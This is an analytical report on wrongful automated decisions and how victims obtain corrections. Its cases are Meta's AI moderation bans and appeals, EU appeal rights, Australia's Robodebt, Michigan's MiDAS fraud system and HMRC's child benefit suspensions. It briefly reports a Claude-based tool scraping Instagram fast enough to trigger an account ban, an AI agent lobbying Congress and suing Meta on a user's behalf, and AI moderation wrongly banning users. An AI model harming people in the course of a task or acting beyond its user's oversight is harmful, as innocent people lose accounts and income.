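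The *New York Times* published a more detailed investigation in July 2026. It followed people such as Camille Hanson, who taught English online with her husband from Portugal. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how Hanson woke one night in March to find that Meta had marked the business's accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. The accounts had nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

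Athenia Rodney ran JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Meta banned six of her accounts in 2025 over alleged child exploitation. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC, the Better Business Bureau and a state consumer office, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, all without success. Sponsors who checked the group's social media found an account with only 500 followers and doubted that it was genuine.

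The newspaper asked Meta to review five banned accounts. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report on the investigation, *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), Meta found that it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for a legitimate reason. Hackers had taken over the other two, including Rodney's. Meta restored both hacked accounts, and Hanson received an email in which the company apologized and said her account complied with its rules after all.

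Four of these five cases involved errors or hacked accounts, but reporters choose cases that look like mistakes, so the cases don't show how many banned users are innocent. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals, but the signatures don't show who was wrongly banned. Finding out would require people to examine a random sample of rejected appeals as carefully as Meta examined these five cases.

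Still, the cases show that Meta could find mistakes when it looked again. They also suggest that a large following isn't enough to get an error fixed. Hanson's followers gave her no way to reach anyone at Meta who could help, while Rodney, who had a much smaller public profile, got her account back when a newspaper asked about it. The newspaper's question seems to have been the reason, though a large following may make a reporter more likely to take an interest.

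Restored accounts were sometimes suspended again. Roberto Suarez, an influencer with more than 500,000 followers, got his account back after a ban, but Meta suspended him again a few weeks later for alleged copyright violations. He denied the violations, and Meta restored the account soon after the newspaper asked about it. Meta corrected these cases individually and did not announce any change to its rules or software in response.

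Some banned users now use AI agents to contest their bans. Koebler (2026), in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta*, describes a man who said Meta had closed his accounts because it detected his AI agent. He said the agent then wrote to members of Congress and filed a lawsuit against the company. Agents make it much easier to approach politicians and courts, but, as with the AI-written complaints to credit bureaus, politicians and courts may give these appeals less attention once many people send them.

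### Fewer errors, but worse odds for each victim

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely more on AI systems to enforce its rules. Within months it had laid off thousands of employees, including some who enforced those rules. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, cites a *Financial Times* report that by June large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. For some kinds of violation, Meta aimed to automate at least 90% by the end of the year. Some employees warned that the automation was happening too fast and with too little oversight.

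Meta says that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* adds that people still set the policies, train the models, check their performance and handle high-risk decisions. But even if the models make fewer errors, a person they wrongly ban could be less likely to get their account back.

Suppose human reviewers wrongly ban 100,000 people and appeals restore 40% of their accounts, leaving 60,000 people permanently banned. An AI system that makes 13% fewer errors would wrongly ban 87,000 people. If appeals then restored only 20% of their accounts, 69,600 people would stay banned, 16% more than under human review.

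More generally, if a system makes E wrongful bans and restores a share c of them, the number of people who remain banned is E × (1 − c). Automation leaves more people banned when

0.87 × (1 − c_AI) > 1 − c_human.

If human reviewers reversed 40% of their wrongful bans, the AI system would have to reverse at least 31% of its own to leave no more people wrongfully banned. If the reviewers reversed less than 13%, the AI system would leave fewer people wrongfully banned even if it reversed none. Meta has not published the reversal rates needed to tell which case applies.

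Appeals may work less well when similar software makes both decisions. When a tired human moderator misreads an advert, the colleague who reviews the appeal will often judge it differently. A model that mistakes an English teacher's adverts for a scam may well repeat the mistake on appeal, and may also ban other English teachers. However, software is fast enough to read a whole account, and engineers can correct any fault they find for everyone. Meta's new models might also catch mistakes by its older tools, if the two differ enough.

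The 13% figure is weak evidence about the bans that the *New York Times* examined, because it compares Meta's new AI tools with people, and Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, pointed out that the company's older tools had made all five. Meta also considers its bans of the hacked accounts correct, because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. If its error figures follow the same logic, Rodney's ban would not count as a mistake, even though she had done nothing wrong.

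Automated customer service can also create new victims. In May 2026 hackers exploited a flaw in Meta's support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

### Election accounts in autumn 2026

The automated systems also restricted people with far more influence than Hanson or Rodney. In late September, Sherrod Brown's US Senate campaign in Ohio lost half of its Facebook ads. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, which was holding nationwide protests against President Trump. Ten days later, it suspended an account that Angie Nixon, a Democratic US Senate candidate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained that Meta was restricting its reach.

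| Campaign | What was offline or restricted | Time to restoration | How the problem became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Kings | Instagram account | Visible after about 90 minutes; full access after about 4 hours | Organisers' posts and press coverage |
| Angie Nixon | Instagram account for Latino voters | About an hour | Post on X during a rally |
| Lula | Ad accounts and, the campaign said, sharing of some posts | No date published; the court was still seeking proof of equal treatment 9 days after the complaint | Petition to the electoral court |
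| Sherrod Brown | Half of the campaign's Facebook ads | Many still off after 48 hours | Newsletter to supporters |

These times are much shorter than the months that some ordinary users waited, but publicity may not explain all the difference. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports that, according to Meta, an automated review caught the mistake after about an hour. If that is right, the account might have been restored just as fast without publicity. Meta hasn't said how often such reviews restore little-known accounts.

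Nixon complained to Meta on X, where she still had an account. Ferguson (2026) reports in *Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate's Instagram Page?* that the page was back an hour later, though an allied protest group put the interruption at "well over an hour". Carbonaro (2026) writes in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the suspension notice gave her until 25 April 2027 to appeal. A long deadline helps someone who is slow to notice a ban, but Nixon needed a fast decision because the election was a week away.

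Brown's experience suggests that prominent people do not always get quick service. Brown (2026), in *A technical glitch on Facebook just cost us thousands*, told supporters that the campaign's ads had stopped running without notice and that the campaign was not entirely sure why. As a former senator in a closely watched race, Brown could easily complain publicly. However, the newsletter was partly a fundraising appeal, which gave the campaign a reason to stress the damage.

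### What the publicity brought to light

Meta first blamed the No Kings suspension on unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, which made the account look like a bot. The coalition didn't believe the explanation. Even so, the public argument revealed a possible fault that could affect anyone who uses an AI assistant to browse Instagram. The man in Koebler's article gave a similar reason for his ban, but Meta had not publicly apologised to him within a day. (His ban may have been justified. His own account doesn't settle that.)

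According to IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* (2026), Democratic senators and state attorneys general questioned Meta about the suspension. In a statement that month, the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error, and asked why No Kings had not been in cross-check. The Board had criticised how hard it was for civil society groups to get on the cross-check list nearly four years earlier, but No Kings, a coalition that said millions of people attended its events, still didn't seem to be on it.

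Lula's campaign had to go to court, where it filed its complaint on 10 October. Five days later, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. On 19 October the court found Meta's response insufficient and gave it 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate.

In one of the errors the campaign cited, Meta's automatic translation changed a comment calling the rival candidate, Flávio Bolsonaro, a "future prisoner" to "future president". Bolsonaro's supporters had little reason to report that mistake. An error that favours one side can still come to light when an opponent is watching closely, but most users have no such opponent.

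Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical faults. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which weakened that explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. None of these cases shows on its own that Meta acted for political reasons. To test whether it did, an investigator would need to know how often the systems restricted comparable accounts on each side.

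According to Wallace, Meta's reply to the court listed 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review any automated restriction of either presidential campaign's ad account within two hours. The runoff campaign lasted only three weeks, so losing a week of advertising could have done irreparable damage. Clegg's argument about wide audiences is strong here, and a quick review avoids the problems of leaving harmful posts up for days. Still, Hanson had waited a week for an automated rejection. Meta could promise the presidential campaigns a two-hour review because there were so few of them.

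### A legal right to appeal in Europe

Through its Digital Services Act, the European Union tries to give everyone a way to challenge platforms' decisions that doesn't depend on whom they know. Platforms must give reasons when they remove posts or suspend accounts, and must give users at least six months to appeal for free. Qualified staff must supervise appeal decisions, and platforms may not rely solely on automation.

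According to European Commission figures, users challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own appeal systems in the Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed about 30%, or nearly 50 million. Most of those users can't have had help from a newspaper or a senator. This is strong evidence against the broadest version of the claim that only people with an audience get mistakes against them fixed.

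The totals combine many platforms, and the removal of a single comment counts the same as the loss of a business account. As with the Medicare appeals, they can't show how many unchallenged decisions were wrong. They also don't show whether a user with a million followers has a better chance on appeal than one with a hundred. Meta could work this out from its own records, and a regulator could ask it to.

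Users who lose an appeal can take it to a certified dispute body outside the company. They pay little or nothing, and the platform normally pays the fees. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed. Very few internal appeals get an outside review. If appeals came in at a steady rate, platforms would have received about 41 million in those six months. Even if only a tenth of those concerned the three platforms, about one in 2,300 led to an outside review.

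Many users who find these bodies don't get a decision. The Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Ireland, had received nearly 10,000 disputes by the time of its first transparency report in 2025, and about a third were eligible. It had issued more than 1,500 decisions, over three-quarters of them against the platform. Users won some of these by default because the platform had not supplied the post, so the share doesn't measure how often platforms had judged a post wrongly. Platforms also don't have to carry out the decisions.

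A right to appeal is also less useful if users can't make their case. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had breached the Act by not letting people add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Without room for an explanation, someone in Rodney's position could not point out that the logins had come from Seattle and Singapore while she was in Atlanta.

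Rodney lives outside the EU and doesn't have these rights, but the Hansons do because they live in Portugal. The law entitled them to an appeal that wasn't decided by software alone, and to an outside review if they lost. If no person at Meta looked at Camille Hanson's appeal before the company rejected it, Meta would appear to have broken the rule on appeals. Meta also told her that she could not request another review, which could easily have led her to think she had no options left.

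## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Unlike Camille Hanson, who couldn't get anyone at Meta to reconsider her ban, Australians on benefits could take a disputed debt to an independent tribunal. Hundreds won there against a scheme nicknamed Robodebt. The government kept using the scheme's calculation for everyone else until November 2019, when it was about to lose in open court.

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme through Centrelink, its benefits service, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law. Most of what the public knows about their conduct comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). This public inquiry, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, could compel evidence.

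### How averaging created debts

People on benefits told Centrelink what they had earned each fortnight, and the law based each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's income. The Tax Office, however, held employers' figures for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains how the scheme combined the two:

1. The department took a person's annual employment income from Tax Office records.
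2. It spread that income evenly over the year's fortnights.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, it demanded repayment of the benefit they would not have received on the higher income.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns $26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then loses the job. From January to June the worker truthfully reports no income and receives a full benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. The worker's average income is $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight, so the supposed overpayment in each fortnight on benefits is

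0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450.

Over 13 fortnights this comes to $5,850, and a 10% penalty would raise it to $6,435. The worker actually owes nothing.

In practice the department often averaged over the employment dates the employer supplied, according to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Correct dates would have protected this worker, but not someone who stayed on an employer's books all year and worked irregular shifts. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* adds that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

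Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Under the same simplified rules, someone who is on benefits all year and earns an undeclared $200 a fortnight for half the year is overpaid $650. Averaged over the year, their income is $100 a fortnight, so the calculation finds no debt and they have no reason to complain.

Before Robodebt, staff seldom used averaging, and usually when the recipient agreed that their income had been steady. Otherwise, a compliance officer would examine the file and could require the employer to supply information. Robodebt left that work to the recipient, who might need payslips from five years earlier. Carney (2018), in *Robo-Debt Illegality*, notes that only 7% of mismatches with tax records had previously led to debts. Staff had reviewed only about 20,000 files a year, out of hundreds of thousands of mismatches, so this figure doesn't prove that recipients in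 the other 93% of cases owed nothing.

The department had better evidence that averaging was inaccurate. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, though some of the differences may have been small. In a 2015 trial with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond when the department tried to contact them.

Under Robodebt, the department averaged the income of people who didn't reply, so silence could create an error rather than just leave an existing one uncorrected, as it did in the fraud and credit cases. *Robo-debt should be legally dead* (Carney, 2019) recounts the case of Deanna Amato, a local government employee who learned of her alleged debt only when the government took her tax refund in January 2019.

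### Complaints and the government's reply

The scheme began in July 2015 with staff doing much of the processing, and a largely automated online version followed in July 2016. Some of the early warnings came from employees. In 2016, compliance officer Colleen Taylor told her supervisor and then more senior managers that the process couldn't gather the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of the Royal Commission.

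Public complaints grew in December 2016 and soon strained the department's complaints system. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, pressed ministers about averaging, and a campaign called #NotMyDebt gathered people's stories online. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017. The Ombudsman knew that the scheme was affecting tens of thousands of people, so at most about 3% of them had complained to the office.

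Much of the public argument was about an "error rate". About 80% of the first letters sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% errors. The department replied that these letters only asked for information. But the more serious errors were among the 80%, which included people whose debts the department calculated by averaging because they hadn't replied. In later versions of the scheme, the department used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts.

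The publicity led to some improvements. In early 2017 Alan Tudge, the human services minister, made the system easier to use and added a manual step before any averaging. From February to August the department also paused income averaging for people who had received a letter but not finished the review. These changes probably spared some people a false debt, but the department kept the rule that produced such debts.

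The Royal Commission found that the government also singled out complainants in the media, where Tudge used information about individual benefit recipients to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage criticism. Holmes called his use of this information an abuse of power, made worse because many of the people it was likely to deter were vulnerable and depended on his department for their income.

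Such tactics give people more to lose by complaining, and some did seem to be afraid. Senator Rachel Siewert, who chaired a 2017 parliamentary inquiry, told Pro Bono Australia that many submissions were confidential or anonymous, which she took as a sign that people felt intimidated.

The Royal Commission found that Christian Porter, then social services minister, misled the public about the rate of complaints and the scheme's lawfulness (The New Daily, 2023). It concluded that the scheme would probably have ended if Porter had promptly asked for advice on its legal basis in early 2017.

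### How officials misled the Ombudsman

In January 2017 the Ombudsman opened an investigation of the whole scheme. Richard Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, published the results that April in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). He criticised the planning, testing and communication, and made eight recommendations, all of which the department accepted. But he also found that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt" (quoted in Computerworld's *Ombudsman*, 2017). This could be true for someone who entered every payslip correctly, but it didn't help people who had no payslips or didn't reply.

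Glenn did not know how much Social Services was hiding. Its lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. The department first withheld this advice from the Ombudsman, then handed it over but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the concerns. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy head of Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

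The Royal Commission criticised the Ombudsman's office too. The office could have compelled officials to explain gaps in their answers and could have obtained its own legal advice, but it relied heavily on an assurance from the head of Social Services. Both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

Something similar happened in 2019, when Renée Leon, who by then headed Human Services, pressed the Ombudsman's office to remove a section on legality from its draft follow-up report. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) published the report without that section and reported "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations.

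### How the department lost cases and kept the rule

On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and part-time member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data couldn't prove a debt. He ordered the department to recalculate one person's debt from fortnightly pay records. Carney made four more such rulings that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

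The tribunal had two tiers. The first heard welfare cases in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the case and its outcome public, but the department did not appeal Carney's decisions, so each one helped only a single claimant. Other claimants could not find the rulings, and the department did not tell other tribunal members about them or about its decision not to appeal.

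The Royal Commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the department's use of averaging left the tribunal unsatisfied that a debt was accurate. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 cases, but Holmes found that these decisions hadn't considered the relevant law. The department cited the disagreement as a reason to keep averaging, although an appeal was the obvious way to resolve it.

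The Law Society Journal's *Bringing robo-debts before the law* reports that the government had raised 500,281 debts, worth $1.25 billion, by March 2019. The 545 tribunal decisions equal about one per 900 debts. Claimants won 79% of these cases, but as with the Medicare appeals, the success rate can't show how many of the other debts were wrong. The legal reasoning in Carney's rulings was much more informative because it applied to every debt based only on averaging.

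An agency has a strong incentive to accept such defeats quietly. Dropping one typical debt cost the government about $2,500. If an appeal had only a 1% chance of ending the scheme, the expected loss was 1% of $1.25 billion, or $12.5 million. Officials may not have done this calculation, but at least one of their lawyers, advising on a May 2018 decision, noted that an appeal would bring the question of illegality into the open and undermine the "whole approach". Social Services dropped its appeal in that case. Officials also said they wanted to spare claimants further proceedings, but Holmes regarded this explanation with some cynicism.

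Some senior officials also avoided learning what the tribunal had decided. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the branch responsible for welfare appeals, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). When Leon saw one of Carney's decisions in early 2018, she asked the department's chief counsel, "Did we make an error?" The chief counsel told her the department had not.

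Many people got their debts changed without going to the tribunal. By March 2019, the department had reduced 57,386 debts, partly waived 24,788 and fully waived 31,160. If those groups don't overlap, it had changed about 23% of all the debts. Most of these people can't have had a public following, so it was possible to get an individual correction without one. But the department kept using the method that made many of these changes necessary, even after making more than 100,000 of them.

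The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. It found that the deaths it knew of may have prompted reviews of those particular cases, but that neither department substantively reviewed how it was raising debts.

### The court cases that ended averaging

By 2019, officials had already received or ignored several warnings that averaging might be unlawful.

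| Date | Source of the warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers | Sent Cabinet a proposal in March 2015 that did not mention averaging |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, in a conference paper | Emailed a summary to the head of Human Services that evening, but did not seek outside advice |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz, in draft advice | Paid the firm but never had the advice finalised |
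| March 2019 | Government solicitors, in draft advice on a lawsuit | Took five months to put the question to the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government legal adviser | Stopped raising debts solely from averages in November |

Madeleine Masterton brought the lawsuit discussed in the March 2019 advice. She had asked the Federal Court on 4 February to review her debt, and the department recalculated it five days later. An agency that withdraws a debt can argue that the court has nothing left to decide, so it can keep conceding individual cases without a judgment against its rule. Holmes found that the government deliberately tried to avoid such a judgment.

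The government solicitors thought that Masterton's case had good prospects, and they recommended a more senior opinion. In June, Amato brought a second case. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September, and in October barristers advised the government that it had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. Leon told the new minister, Stuart Robert, about the opinion only on 29 October. On 19 November Robert announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, and the government conceded Amato's case shortly before trial. It closed the whole scheme on 30 June 2020.

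Publicity alone did not stop the averaging, which continued for almost three years after the scheme got intense coverage in early 2017. Neither Masterton nor Amato was famous when she sued. This is evidence that publicity does not reliably lead operators to fix errors. The Apple Card's owners could drop a waiting period at little cost, whereas the Australian government had built promised savings of $4.8 billion into its budgets.

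Legal advice alone had not stopped averaging either, since Clayton Utz had already found the practice impermissible in draft advice. The court cases forced the government to defend averaging by a fixed date, and a Federal Court judgment would have been public and binding in later cases. Unpublished tribunal decisions put officials under much less pressure.

Legal aid was probably essential too. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service, represented both women. The average debt was about $2,200, according to one figure in the Law Society Journal, and few people would pay a lawyer to fight the government in the Federal Court over that amount. The Royal Commission recommended that the government take this kind of public-interest work into account when it next reviewed legal aid funding.

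The earlier publicity may still have helped. The government did not renew Carney's tribunal term when it ended in September 2017. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny, and Carney later said leaving had freed him to criticise the scheme openly. His 2018 article, together with a tribunal decision, prompted Social Services to consult Clayton Utz. The campaigns may also have helped people realise their debts could be wrong and lawyers see the need for a test case. These influences are hard to separate within one scheme, though officials found comparable errors faster or slower in Michigan and Britain.

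### Refunds and compensation

Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it cancelled debts based wholly or partly on it, whether or not the person had complained. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. More than two and a half years earlier, Carney's first ruling had applied the same reasoning about averaging to only one person's case.

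The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Eligible people received about $112 million in 2022. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the government had not handed over during the class action, according to a timeline from the claimants' lawyers reproduced by North Coast Voices. The lawyers appealed the settlement in 2024, alleging that officials had gone ahead with the scheme knowing it was unlawful.

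In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, according to *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services. Legal costs and up to $60 million for administration bring the total to $548.5 million. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) puts the cost of all repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The A$2.4 billion fits the other figures only if the $1.751 billion in cancelled debts already includes the refunds, so the refunds shouldn't be added to the cancelled debts.

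Nearly 450,000 people were eligible for the second settlement, according to the Mansfield Courier's *$548m settlement reached for robodebt victims* (2025). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. Divided equally among 450,000 people, the $475 million would come to about $1,060 each, but only people who registered could get a share. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, with late applications possible until 15 May. Anyone who missed the notice, or distrusted another official message about a Centrelink debt, would get nothing.

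The lawyers expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment of their harm would wait until at least mid-2028.

The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme cost the government $971 million and brought in $406 million, a net loss of $565 million before the second settlement.

### What has changed since

The department no longer matches annual tax data as it did under Robodebt, and a new tribunal has replaced the old one. Holmes recommended that the new tribunal publish first-tier welfare decisions that reach significant legal conclusions, and that the departments bring important rulings to senior officials' attention. She also proposed a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

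The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on preparing budget proposals and responding to the Ombudsman. But according to BTW Media, the government's March 2026 update still listed important work on the framework for automated decisions, and on auditing those decisions, as ongoing.

In *Australian Social Services Scandals*, Carney (2026) argues that Australia has improved remedies for individual welfare grievances but still doesn't deal adequately with systemic harm. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), he imagines another flawed automated scheme and asks how citizens would discover that automation might be at fault. Publishing tribunal decisions would help others with the same false debt, but only after someone had recognised the error and appealed.

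## False fraud findings in Michigan and stopped child benefit in Britain

Averaged income also led to false accusations in the United States. From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. The agency took nearly two years to stop this. In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), wrongly stopped child benefit for thousands of families, but it paused the programme within three months. Few of the victims in either place had a public following, so fame can't explain why HMRC acted sooner.

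### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS looked for differences between what workers told the agency when claiming benefits and what their employers told it, as the legal advocate Steve Gray explained to Michigan Public (2015), a radio network. Many differences have innocent causes. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes lawsuits alleging that the system deferred to employers who said a worker had quit, and so didn't qualify for benefits, when they had laid the worker off.

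Wages also caused false mismatches. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the findings reversed at that stage of a later review to averaging quarterly wages. As in Robodebt, averaging could credit people with income in weeks when they had earned nothing. Suppose a worker drew $300 a week for seven such weeks and truthfully reported no earnings. If the agency demands all $2,100 back, Michigan's penalty of four times the overpayment adds $8,400, and the worker owes $10,500 plus interest.

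Before making a finding, MiDAS placed a questionnaire in the person's online benefits account and allowed ten days for a reply. It treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud. But it also examined claims going back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. People who had been back at work for years had no reason to log in.

They then had 30 days to appeal against a finding they might not know about. Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits in 2013, told Northern Express that she simply got a bill in the mail for almost $9,000. Other people found out when the state took part of their wages or their tax refund. A lawyer quoted in a *Guardian* report, which is copied in the AI Incident Database, said that even those who saw the notice may not have realised they could appeal.

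In *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, a woman contested findings made against her in 2014, but the agency refused to reopen her case because she had protested after the deadline. The dispute was back before the Michigan Court of Appeals in May 2023.

### The review of people who had not appealed

Gray, a law professor who ran a non-profit project for unemployed workers, noticed a surge in fraud cases around the time MiDAS started. The agency recorded more than 26,000 cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. An adviser with many falsely accused clients could see the surge when a single accused worker couldn't. Government Technology reports that appeal judges' decisions and internal records obtained under freedom of information law pointed to faults in transferring data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. Officials would not say why MiDAS had accused innocent people.

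The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says it began having staff review every potential fraud case in August 2015. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, fully automated fraud findings ended in September, after pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit filed that month. The Sugar Law Center, a legal non-profit in Detroit, was one of the plaintiffs, according to the agency (2017).

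Ending the automated decisions did not help people the system had already accused. In 2016 the agency and the US Department of Labor re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from this review, which covered fewer than half of the cases MiDAS had flagged. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called for a review of the rest.

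The complete review gave a lower figure. According to IEEE Spectrum, MiDAS had decided 40,195 cases by algorithm alone, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff had been involved in another 22,589. Since the agency reversed about 44,000 findings in total, roughly 44% of the cases with some human involvement must also have been wrong. Michigan has since passed a law requiring a person to verify fraud findings. This should help, but the error rate in those 22,589 cases suggests that it won't be enough if staff mostly trust the computer.

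WKAR (2017), another Michigan broadcaster, says the roughly 62,000 cases in the completed review involved people who had not appealed. The review therefore measured the error rate among decisions that nobody challenged, which was about 70%. The American insurance figures could not provide this rate. Some of these people may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, because the agency was reviewing whether they had committed fraud. The complaint rate is unclear because the total number of people who appealed is unclear.

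The agency began refunding $20.8 million to people whose findings it had reversed, whether or not they had complained. Far fewer people received compensation for the harm. The state resisted paying damages until 2022, when Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that victims could seek them. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused, an average of about $6,700 each before any legal costs. An earlier ruling, described by the State of Michigan (2022), had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. This excluded those who had paid earliest, when hardly anyone understood what was going wrong.

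### How travel records stopped child benefit

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million British families, and parents generally have to live in the United Kingdom to receive it. HMRC wanted to find people who had moved abroad without telling it. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, explains how it tried:

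1. The Home Office, the interior ministry, compared child benefit records with passenger information from airlines.
2. It gave HMRC the names of parents who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or more.
3. HMRC removed some obvious mistakes.
4. It suspended the remaining parents' payments and wrote to them asking for proof that they lived in the UK.
5. It ended the payments of anyone who didn't reply.

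The airline data could make someone on holiday look like an emigrant. The data included passengers who had booked but stayed at home, and left out return journeys by ferry, train or road. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked tax records for signs of a current British job before contacting anyone, which removed about one match in eight.

For the full programme in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It thought they lacked the experience to make this check, so it moved the check to the end of the process. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the programme had begun. Some parents came under suspicion over trips they took before their child was born. For trips to most European countries, parents got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

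HMRC stopped child benefit payments in 23,794 cases. By 27 July 2026 it had confirmed that about 14,400 of the parents were eligible and about 9,300 were not, according to a letter to Parliament by its chief executive, Marks (2026). About 61% of the suspensions had therefore affected eligible families. In Northern Ireland the share was 90%, or 744 of 826.

The ineligible total may include some entitled families who never replied, because the published figures don't count them separately. A failure to reply is better evidence against a claimant here than it was in Michigan, since emigrants are unlikely to answer a letter sent to a British address. Still, the number of ineligible parents fell from 9,600 to 9,300 between March and July as HMRC reconsidered cases at claimants' request.

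As in Michigan, the first results overstated the error rate. Of the cases HMRC had closed by the end of November 2025, 92% were eligible. Parents who still lived at their old address and badly needed the money presumably replied quickly, while HMRC decided most of the ineligible cases in January and February. An operator that judged the system only by the first people to get in touch would have thought it almost useless.

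### How parents in Northern Ireland found the pattern

Many families in Northern Ireland use Dublin Airport because its flights are cheaper and more frequent, then take a bus home across a border with no passport checks. The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025) describes a Belfast mother, called Maria in the article, who flew from Belfast to Italy in May 2025 and returned through Dublin. When HMRC wrote to her with the date and destination of her flight and said "we have no record of your return", she could see at once what had gone wrong.

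Mark Toal, a health service worker whose family had gone to England through Dublin in 2022, could too. HMRC asked him for boarding passes from that trip, which he had thrown away long before. Dáire Hughes, a local member of Parliament, was helping 14 families with the same problem. The Detail, an investigative news site in Belfast, published the parents' stories in October, and national news organisations followed. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes how families elsewhere then came forward. One man had flown from London to France and come home by ferry.

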